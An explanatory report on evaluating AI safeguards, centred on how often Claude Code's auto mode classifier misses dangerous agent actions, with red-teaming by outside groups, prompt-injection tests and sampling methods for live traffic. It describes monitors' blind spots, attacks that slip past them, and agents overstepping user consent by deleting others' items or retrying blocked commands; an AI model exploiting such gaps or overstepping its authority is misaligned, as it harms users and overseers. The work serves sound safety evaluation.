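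In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models and compared their steering errors on recordings with the share of simulated trips they completed. Ignoring its sign, the correlation was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This figure excludes the half of the models with the largest errors on recordings, which probably lowered it, but a developer usually has to choose among fairly good models. In 12 comparisons between models that differed in one design choice, the model with the lowest squared steering error drove best in only six.

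For example, two driving models had similar average errors on recordings, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. The model that crashed typically turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake like this hardly changes an average over thousands of images, but it puts the car off the road in the simulator.

The correlation rose considerably, to 0.77, when the researchers added images from cameras facing left and right. Those images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course, so they test whether a model can recover. The equivalent for a permission check would be a test corpus that includes what agents do after a refusal.

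*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 models on longer and more complex simulated routes and found that the better measures from 2018 predicted driving less well there. Two error measures that had correlated at about 0.65 with completed trips in the earlier study correlated at 0.22 and 0.56 with a broader driving score. The researchers' own measure, which gives more weight to moments when a model is uncertain, reached 0.69. On a small remote-controlled car outdoors, however, a plain average error predicted the driving score better than their measure did.

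Other researchers have changed what they score on recordings. A benchmark called NAVSIM takes the path a model proposes for the next four seconds and checks it for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, while the other cars keep to their recorded paths. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for models tested both on recordings and in a simulator. For seven models, the distance between the proposed and the recorded path had no significant relationship with the driving score in the simulator. NAVSIM scores, available for eight models, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with that driving score.

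That is a strong relationship, but the eight models ranged from poor to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the five with the best NAVSIM scores, the correlation falls to 0.6 by the same calculation, although five models are too few to prove much. SafeDrive came third on recordings and fifth in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to its caution, since it had the best collision score but may have driven too slowly. This explanation doesn't fit their data very well, because two models that moved ahead of SafeDrive in the simulator rankings had lower progress scores on recordings. Aich and colleagues also found NAVSIM's type of score a weaker guide than their own measure.

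*DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from real traffic, also gives mixed results. The model with the largest error on its difficult recordings also drove worst in simulation, but the two tests ranked two better models in different orders. Difficult recordings can apparently be used to identify a very weak model more reliably than to rank two decent ones.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons for such disagreements. Recordings test a model in situations that an expert driver got into, not those the model's own driving would create. They often penalise a sensible manoeuvre because the expert chose a different one, and they typically omit other drivers' reactions. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that recordings can't measure a model's ability to recover from its own errors. All these limitations also apply to testing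 monitors that can redirect an agent.

The fourth reason is that the results of interactive tests depend partly on the simulator, the controls and chance. A simulated customer who gives up after one refusal could make the shop's permission check look better than it is. The first survey therefore recommends at least one test on real recordings and one interactive test, which seems sensible for safeguards too. The driving correlations can't turn a safeguard's test score into a forecast, because the tasks and measures are too different.

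### When the model changes after the test

A safeguard can pass both kinds of test and then get worse when somebody updates the model it depends on. Language models represent a text internally as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A probe is a small classifier that uses such numbers to decide, for example, whether a prompt is harmful. Probes need little extra computation because the model calculates the numbers anyway. But after an update, the same prompt may produce different numbers from the ones the probe was trained on.

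In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this by training a classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, then altering the embeddings without retraining it. With a disturbance they describe as 2 per cent, AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier was more than 80 per cent confident in 72 per cent of its mistakes. A builder who monitored only its confidence might not notice the failure.

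The disturbance was much larger than 2 per cent suggests. In the main version, Sahoo and colleagues added random noise of about 0.02 to each of the 896 numbers in an embedding of length 1. The added noise has a length of about 0.6, enough to turn the embedding by roughly 30 degrees, not the 1 degree the paper mentions. They also report near-random results after adding the same fixed vector to every embedding, which is hard to explain because this should move every score by almost the same amount and leave their order nearly unchanged. They warn that real updates may behave differently from their simulation.

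Real updates did behave differently in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, November 2026). Shire and Kim trained probes on public models, set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts, and then ran the unchanged probes on newer versions of the models. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates, testing two of the updates on two datasets each. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by at least half in one and changed less in the other seven. AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

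In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent when the instruction-following version of Mistral's 7B model replaced the base version. Recall also rose, from 40 to 79 per cent, because the update raised the scores of both harmful and benign prompts. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect and cut recall from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent. In both cases the probe still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones about as well as before, so AUC hardly changed. But a safeguard acts on a threshold, and the first update moved scores above it while the second moved them below.

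Most of the large increases followed the step from a raw model to one that follows instructions, which is a bigger change than a routine update. In the eight comparisons that started from a model that already followed instructions, the false-positive rate more than doubled in one, fell by about 95 per cent in another, and changed less in the other six. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups also differed in how the models read the prompts, so the type of update may not be the only cause. They studied fairly small public models. A filter that runs on a separate model would not have this problem, though an updated chatbot may write answers in a style that the filter handles less well.

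The false-positive rate is easy to restore. A builder can keep a store of benign prompts, run them through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1 per cent of them. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this, the rate returned to within about 2 per cent of its target, without any new labels. Recall then depends on the new model and may be lower than before. The builder also needs labelled harmful prompts to measure it.

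Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set with different kinds of case. They also propose a simple measure of change, which is the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. Suppose that, out of 1,000 refund requests, the shop's updated check blocks 20 that it used to allow and allows 20 that it used to block. The overall share of blocked refunds stays the same, but the measure is 4 per cent, and the builder can read those 40 cases to see whether the changes are improvements. The measure misses changes to an answer's content that leave the type of outcome the same, so Abbas and colleagues would score the answers separately.

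Recall can also fall when the builder changes nothing, because attackers adapt to a safeguard that stays the same.

### The tested system and the one in use

A builder can repeat its tests after an update because it knows when the update happened, which outsiders often don't. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI developers and seven companies that host models disclose about changes after release. They call a change silent if it affects what users experience and the provider doesn't disclose it. An undisclosed change to a safety filter counts, even if the model itself stays the same.

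Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, and all nine gave their models dated or numbered names. None published enough for an outsider to match an answer from the live service to the evaluation of the system that produced it. A name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model several times. Tying each name to one model would solve only part of the problem, because the filters, hidden instructions and rules for choosing between models can all change separately.

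*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also found that none of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) let outsiders link a published safety evaluation to the system it was serving. Small tests in the paper showed that behaviour could differ between hosts of the same DeepSeek model, between languages and over 30 days. Outsiders could not tell whether an update, a filter or something else was responsible.

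Both reviews examined public information, so they don't prove that any provider was serving a different system from the one it had tested. Providers may keep careful internal records, but a reader who finds a recall of 90 per cent in a company's safety report can't check whether that figure describes the filter now in use. Running a new test may not be straightforward either, because the terms of service of six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's review restrict benchmarking or may discourage it.

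## Claude Code's auto mode, measured in several ways

Anthropic and several outside groups have measured what share of dangerous actions auto mode, the permission check in Claude Code, misses. Their figures range from under 6 to 81 per cent. Most of the spread comes from differences in the cases they used, how those cases were labelled and which parts of the system they tested.

### How auto mode decides

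Auto mode replaces the permission prompts that Claude Code would otherwise show its users. Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check, as do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later. A Claude model acting as a classifier judges everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and web requests.

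The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a yes-or-no answer. If the answer is to block, a slower review reasons about the same action and makes the final decision. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's actions. They don't read the agent's explanations, which might bias them toward approval, or the results of earlier actions, which might contain hostile instructions. Anthropic accepts that the classifier therefore lacks some relevant information. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

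A separate probe scans web pages, files and other incoming material for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code blocks an action if the company's server reviews the session but returns no verdict on that action. Anthropic also warns in the documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

### The published figures

Anthropic gave its first three results in the engineering post that introduced auto mode. In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported an independent test. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) added two comparisons with human approval and results from two outside companies, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's safety documentation for its model Claude Opus 5 includes another test, in a web browser. In October, Wu, Chen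 and colleagues (2026) compared auto mode with their own system in *Shall We Approve?*.

| Measurement | Who chose the cases | Who labelled them | Part tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10,000 ordinary actions | Employees' normal use | Not described | Classifier | 0.4% of benign actions blocked |
| Anthropic, 52 overeager actions | Anthropic, from actions that employees denied or somebody flagged later | Anthropic | Classifier | 17% missed |
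| Anthropic, 1,000 generated data leaks | Anthropic | Harmful by design | Classifier | 5.7% missed |
| Ji and colleagues, all 253 actions | Ji and colleagues | Claude Opus, using a fixed answer key | Auto mode, including unchecked edits | 81.0% of unauthorised actions missed |
| Ji and colleagues, 160 of those actions | Ji and colleagues | The same | Classifier | 70.3% of unauthorised actions missed |
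| Anthropic, 1,053 planted commands | Anthropic's study | Dangerous by design | Auto mode against human testers | 89% blocked, against 13.6% by people |
| Anthropic, flagged sessions | Anthropic's safety pipeline | A language model | Whole system in real use | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4%, against 6.3% with manual approval |
| Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic | Apollo Research | Harmful by design | Classifier, before and after changes | Misses fell from 12% to 7% |
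| Trajectory Labs, reported by Anthropic | Trajectory Labs | Attack succeeded or failed | Model and auto mode, with a substitute browser tool | 0 of 720 attacks succeeded |
| Anthropic, browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | A program | Model and auto mode in another product | 0.08% of attacks succeeded, against up to 31.5% without safeguards |
| Wu and colleagues, SABER tasks | An existing benchmark | Rules and a language model | Whole system, with other companies' models | Harm in 14.8% of tasks, against 19.7% with no approval |
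| Wu and colleagues, hidden-harm tasks | Wu and colleagues | A program | Whole system, with other companies' models | Harm in 62.7% of tasks, against 71.6% with no approval |

### Anthropic's first three test sets

Auto mode blocked about 40 of 10,000 actions that Claude Code attempted for Anthropic's employees, a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent (95 per cent interval roughly 0.3 to 0.5 per cent). The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent, so the slower review cleared about 95 per cent of the filter's alarms. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knew that the actions were benign. If it assumed so, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct, and the real false-positive rate would be lower. Other companies might see more false alarms, because by default the classifier treats only the project's own code repository as trusted and may block routine work until somebody specifies which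 other servers belong to the company.

In August, Anthropic added that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a corporate customer, include a block, and called this evidence that auto mode does real work without slowing legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of benign actions, its mistakes were independent, and sessions averaged 26 benign actions, about one session in ten would include a false alarm.

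The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is about nine misses, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic reports a miss rate of 6.6 per cent for the fast filter on the same set, which isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so the company may have averaged several runs. Averaging would reduce the effect of the classifier's inconsistency between runs, but the uncertainty from having only 52 cases would remain.

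The 17 per cent figure may also be too low, for two reasons. First, the set includes only actions that an employee denied or somebody flagged afterwards. This creates verification bias, and the classifier probably misses a larger share of the dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Second, Anthropic tuned the fast filter on this set and also used it to decide what the classifier should read. Such reuse tends to make the chosen design score better than it would on new cases. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its actions to the classifier's input, performance on the set fell. A version that read only the agent's actions had the fewest misses, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

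In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but every attempt so far has done more harm than good.

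The 1,000 generated cases are all attempts to send confidential data to an outside destination. Auto mode missed 5.7 per cent of them. The confidence interval is narrow, about 4 to 7 per cent, but it applies only to invented examples of one kind of harm. Users seldom write anything that could pass for permission to leak a password, so these cases probably lack the apparent permission that causes most of the real misses.

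### Requests with unclear limits

Ji and colleagues built their test around consent. They wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they covered and how much was at stake. Permitted and forbidden items had similar names, so a careless agent could easily delete a colleague's branch along with the user's own. The agent ran in a sealed copy of a working environment and attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unauthorised by the researchers' rules.

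Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 81.0 per cent, with an interval of 74 to 87 per cent. Of all 253 actions, 93 (36.8 per cent) were file edits that never reached the classifier, and 51 of those were unauthorised. The classifier judged the remaining 91 unauthorised actions and missed 64, or 70.3 per cent. It therefore saw 64 per cent of the unauthorised actions (coverage) and caught 30 per cent of those it saw (recall), so auto mode caught 19 per cent overall. Sending every edit to the classifier would have raised that to about 30 per cent, provided it judged edits as accurately as commands.

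The test environment made edits unusually important. It kept lists of jobs, services and stored files in the project folder and replaced the usual command-line tools with stand-ins. When the agent couldn't find the tool it expected, it edited the list, and this counted as changing the item itself. In 49 of the 51 cases, the task was to delete stored files. Editing a local list wouldn't delete anything from most companies' cloud storage, although some teams manage their systems through such files. Without that task, the overall miss rate drops from 81 to 64 per cent.

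Claude Opus, a larger model from Anthropic, labelled each action by comparing it with an answer key. The key lists the permitted items for every request, based on the ticket number, owner and environment the user mentioned. One person then labelled 50 actions independently and agreed with the model on 44, a kappa of 0.82. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6 per cent. If the model got the same share of all 253 labels wrong, about 30 would be incorrect. Even if all 30 were permitted actions counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76 per cent.

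Claude Opus is related to the classifier, and it read the whole conversation, so it may also have seen which actions auto mode had blocked. Either could make its labels agree with auto mode too often, which would make the measured miss rate too low. These biases are therefore unlikely to explain the 81 per cent miss rate.

The false alarms are more open to dispute. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it judged, or 31.9 per cent. Some requests were vague. For example, the answer key counts a remark that an old job "could use attention" as permission to cancel it. Anthropic tells its classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, so some of the blocks counted as mistakes may be what Anthropic intended. Thirteen of the 22 false alarms came from restarting services, where the agent added to the count by retrying blocked commands one at a time.

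Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's 17 per cent to a "fundamentally different workload", and do not regard the two results as contradictory. This seems right, because Anthropic collected mistakes that people had noticed in ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their test shows that the classifier is poor at telling whether an item belongs to the user, which is unsurprising because it can't read the results of the agent's searches. The test doesn't show how often such cases come up.

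The researchers also ran the same 128 requests with no permission check. The agent finished 38 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it. With one run per request, a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

### Auto mode against human approval

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it described the 17 per cent miss rate as a substantial improvement for people who had been running Claude Code with no checks, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand. The August study tested how carefully people review these actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

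| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Because people and auto mode judged the same commands, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent. Human review would have added little to auto mode, since the testers refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed. People refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

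The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Their 13.6 per cent may therefore understate what a developer would catch in a valuable project. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. In Anthropic's usage data, real users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work. The high approval rate suggests that real users are not very vigilant either, although careful users would also approve most prompts, because most concern harmless commands.

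The 89 per cent is a weaker basis for predicting auto mode's own performance. The planted commands were "clearly dangerous" and had nothing to do with the agent's task, so they may have been easier to catch than commands that go too far in trying to complete the task. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, the 1,053 trials are less useful evidence about other commands than 1,053 different commands would be. Anthropic also doesn't report how many benign commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11 per cent of the commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

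Anthropic also compared harm in real use under manual approval and auto mode. A language model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, rating the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

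This is the only measurement in the table that counts harm to real users, but it is hard to interpret. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in experience or in the work they do. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 20 with serious harm that the pipeline caught. If the pipeline flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, although harm was equally common in both groups. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions, so readers can't rule this out or calculate a confidence interval.

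In practice, manual approval also lets some actions run without review. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the terminal version had created rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The comparison may therefore support auto mode over manual approval as people actually use it, but not over careful review of every action.

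### Attacks written by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would block them. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and Apollo retested auto mode on a held-out set. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

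The held-out results are good evidence that the improvement isn't limited to the attacks Apollo had shared. But the fall in misses from 12 to 7 per cent covers both sets, including the attacks that guided the changes. If the old version had also missed 12 per cent of the held-out set, the new one would miss about 8 per cent of it: 6 points from attacks the old version also missed and nearly 2 from attacks it had caught. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks or say whether the new version blocks more harmless actions. It warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

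Apollo Research's own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), calls the work a pilot and contains no miss rates. It also invites other developers to get in touch about similar campaigns, so Apollo has a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it tests. The account raises the problem of how labelers should decide when a monitor ought to step in. An agent may write a risky change into a file and run it an hour later. A tester who expects a block at the first step will count a miss, even if auto mode would have stopped the second step.

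Trajectory Labs tested auto mode against prompt injection, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. It ran each scenario ten times on each of three Claude models, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. But ten runs of the same scenario are closely related, and if only the 72 scenarios are treated as independent, the upper limit is nearer 4 per cent.

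This result provides very little evidence about auto mode, because the attacks hardly ever worked without it. Anthropic gives an average success rate of 0.09 per cent for its latest models with no additional safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models it tested. It also replaced the companies' browser tools with a simple one, which left out any safeguards built into those tools. Anthropic says that the results measure the underlying model more than the full set of safeguards.

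The same test is more informative about automatic review, the equivalent of auto mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when the model had full access and 5.83 per cent with automatic review, a reduction of about two thirds. OpenAI released a new version of automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the figures may already be out of date.

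A safeguard's effect is easier to see when attackers can fool the model it protects. In its documentation for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes an internal test with 129 browser scenarios and ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts when the model reasoned before acting and in 17.8 per cent when it did not. Auto mode, which combines the probe and the classifier, reduced each figure to 0.08 per cent, or one success in 1,290 attempts, so it stopped several hundred attacks from succeeding. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in about 4 per cent of attempts without safeguards and never with auto mode. But Anthropic built the test, and its product for this kind of work, Claude Cowork, always uses the probe, so no customer runs the version without safeguards.

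The documentation also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a "false sense of security". Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher named Rehberger published new attacks later in August that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of every five runs. Rehberger called the samples small. A few successes can't establish how common such attacks are, but they show that a result of 0 in 720 doesn't extend to every attack.

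### Harm that is not visible in the command

Wu and colleagues at Singapore Management University counted how many tasks ended in harm. On SABER, a benchmark of ordinary programming requests that are easy to fulfil in a harmful way, 14.8 per cent of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7 per cent with no approval. On their own benchmark, in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also damages a file, the rates were 62.7 per cent with auto mode and 71.6 per cent with no approval.

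Each of these 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9 per cent of the dangerous tasks and 3.9 per cent of the twins. A classifier that reads only the request and the command can't be expected to tell a dangerous task from its twin, and a stricter one would block more of both. This result is evidence only about what auto mode can detect, not about how often a developer's own tools destroy files.

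None of these percentages measures auto mode as Anthropic sells it. Wu and colleagues used Anthropic's software and rules, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and another company's model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. The runs without approval also used a simpler agent program instead of Claude Code, which may explain part of the difference between 19.7 and 14.8 per cent.

They are outside Anthropic and built their own safeguard, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the system and examines the effects before allowing it. They also designed the hidden-harm benchmark and corrected SABER's labelling rules after finding false positives in their own results. The correction lowered the harm rate for every system and left Caper in first place, so it doesn't seem to have decided the comparison. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, with the same agent and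 the same judging model, the harm rate fell from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent on SABER and from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent on the hidden-harm benchmark. A program checked the final files on the hidden-harm benchmark, which leaves little room for biased labels. The choice of cases matters more there, because the benchmark consists entirely of harms that Caper was built to find.

### Why none of these is the miss rate

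The classifier's miss rate in real use depends on the mix of dangerous actions that agents attempt, which nobody knows. Suppose it misses 17 per cent of ordinary overeager actions and 70 per cent of those that involve confusingly similar names. It would then miss about 22 per cent overall if one dangerous action in ten were of the second kind, and about 44 per cent if half were. A company whose teams share servers and give their jobs similar names could therefore have a much higher miss rate than a developer working alone, even with the same software.

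The figures also measure different things. Anthropic's 17 per cent is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed, while the 14.8 per cent from Wu and colleagues is a share of tasks, most of which would have ended without harm anyway. To convert the first kind of figure into the second, one would need to know how often the agent attempts something dangerous and what it does after a block. An agent that attempted fewer dangerous actions would cause less harm even if the classifier's miss rate stayed at 17 per cent. The miss rate could even rise if the remaining dangerous actions were the subtler ones.

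The groups also did not all test the same classifier. Anthropic's first results came from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, before the changes that followed Apollo's attacks. By November 2026, the default was Claude Sonnet 5, and users could choose another model. The August figures don't include a new test on the 52 overeager actions, so they can't show whether the 17 per cent figure has improved. The fall from 12 to 7 per cent comes from a direct comparison of two versions on attacks that Apollo wrote, not on mistakes that Claude made.

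## Measuring a safeguard on live traffic

Live traffic contains the mix of cases that a safeguard faces in use, and no test corpus is guaranteed to have the same mix. But live traffic comes without labels, and a builder can usually check only a small part of it.

### What flagged cases leave out

Suppose a filter handles a million interactions in a month and flags 5,000 of them. Reviewers read all 5,000 and find that 3,000 are harmful, so precision is 60 per cent. They can't calculate recall, because nobody has read the other 995,000 and some of those may be harmful. If they calculated it from the flagged cases alone, they would get 100 per cent however much the filter had missed, an error known as verification bias.

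To estimate recall, they also have to read a random sample of unflagged cases and weight each one by the number of cases it represents. If they read 2,000 of the 995,000, each represents 497.5.

| | Cases | Read | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 995,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 497.5 | 995 |

The filter therefore missed an estimated 995 harmful cases, and its recall is 3,000 out of 3,995, or 75 per cent. This estimate depends heavily on the two harmful cases found in the sample. Estimated recall would have been 86 per cent if the sample had contained one harmful case, and 67 per cent if it had contained three. The 95 per cent interval for the number of misses runs from about 120 to 3,600, which gives a recall between 45 and 96 per cent.

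### The rule of three

Even if the sample contained no harmful cases, the filter could still be missing some. If a share *p* of unflagged cases is harmful, the chance that *n* random cases include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so testers who find no harmful cases use 3/*n* as an upper limit for *p*, a method known as the rule of three. For 2,000 cases the limit is 0.15 per cent, or about 1,500 misses among the 995,000 unflagged cases, and recall could be as low as 67 per cent.

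To support a claim that recall is at least 95 per cent, reviewers would have to read about 19,000 random unflagged cases without finding a harmful one. Even a filter with 99 per cent recall would pass that test only 56 per cent of the time. To narrow the interval around 75 per cent to 71–79 per cent, they would have to read about 100,000 cases, which is roughly a year's work for one person at a minute per case.

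Small samples cause a similar problem with false alarms. A filter that raises none on 100 benign test cases appears to have perfect precision at any base rate. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text filter in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), therefore calculates precision from the lower limit for recall and the upper limit for the false-positive rate, using Wilson intervals, which remain reliable for small samples. If a filter catches 90 of 100 harmful cases and raises no false alarms on 100 benign ones, this method gives a precision of only 18 per cent when one case in 100 is harmful. The simplest textbook formula would give a false-positive rate of zero with no uncertainty.

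### Drawing suspicious cases more often

Reviewers can find more misses with the same effort if they sample suspicious cases more often and give those cases smaller weights. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a policy. A model gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores or more views are more likely to be sampled. The weights then correct for these unequal chances. In three policy areas, sampling with the score found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

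The risk score doesn't have to be very accurate. When the researchers made it much worse in a simulation, the interval became 63 per cent wider, but the average estimate moved by less than 0.3 per cent. Relying too heavily on the score widened the interval more. It was almost three times as wide when sampling favoured high scores very strongly as when it favoured them moderately, because a few low-scoring violations had enormous weights.

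Targeted sampling is also weak evidence about harm that the scoring model doesn't detect. Suppose a second model marks 20,000 of the 995,000 unflagged interactions as suspicious. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find 40 harmful ones, which implies 800 misses. They also read 1,000 of the other 975,000 and find none. By the rule of three, those 975,000 could still contain about 2,900 misses.

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, and Dobi and colleagues warn that its false positives matter most when harm is rare. A labeller that wrongly marks one harmless item in 1,000 would produce two apparent misses in the reviewers' sample of 2,000 even if the filter had missed nothing. With *s* again as the share of harmful cases that the labeller recognises and *e* as the share of benign ones it wrongly marks, the correction is

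true share = (measured share − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

Both *s* and *e* have to come from a separate check. Pinterest runs this check by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

### Shadow mode and Anthropic's refusal rates

In shadow mode, a safeguard runs on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. The builder learns how often it would flag something, how long it takes and where it disagrees with the safeguard already in use, without blocking anyone by mistake. The log doesn't show which flags are correct, so the builder still has to label a sample. It also doesn't show how people would react to the new safeguard's refusals, because they never see them.

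Anthropic has used shadow mode to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new version on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. A probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5 per cent to a larger classifier. Together they would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries.

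The figures for the first generation come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and those for the later designs from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Design | Measured on | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% of traffic |
| Improved first-generation version, chemical weapons only | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without the classifiers |
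| Last-generation design in the 2026 comparison | Production traffic | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads questions and answers together | Production traffic | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, no probe | Production traffic | 0.036% |
| Final 2026 version | One month in shadow mode | 0.05% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the original system, which had increased refusals by 0.38 points. The two figures are hard to compare. The older one is a difference of about 19 conversations in 5,000, which Anthropic's announcement of the first version, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes as not statistically significant. The older figure is also based on conversations instead of queries, and on classifiers for chemical weapons only. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073 per cent that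 Cunningham and colleagues give for the last-generation design. Two of the designs that needed more compute refused even less than the final version.

Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05 per cent as a refusal rate on "harmless queries", but the paper's figure includes every refused query, including any harmful ones. False alarms therefore make up at most 0.05 per cent of all queries.

The refusal rate provides no evidence about how many harmful queries the system misses, and the paper doesn't report a random sample of the queries the system let through. Cunningham and colleagues instead had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious vulnerability. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it can't show what share of real harmful requests get through.

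### Planted cases

A builder can also test the running system by planting harmful cases in it, as in the study that planted dangerous commands for auto mode and human testers. Nobody needs to label these cases, because the builder already knows they are harmful. At the shop with the refund agent, a tester could submit a fake improper refund every week and check whether it reaches the monitor, whether the monitor raises an alert, and whether an employee then cancels the refund. This tests coverage and response as well as recall, and it will reveal a monitor that has been down for days.

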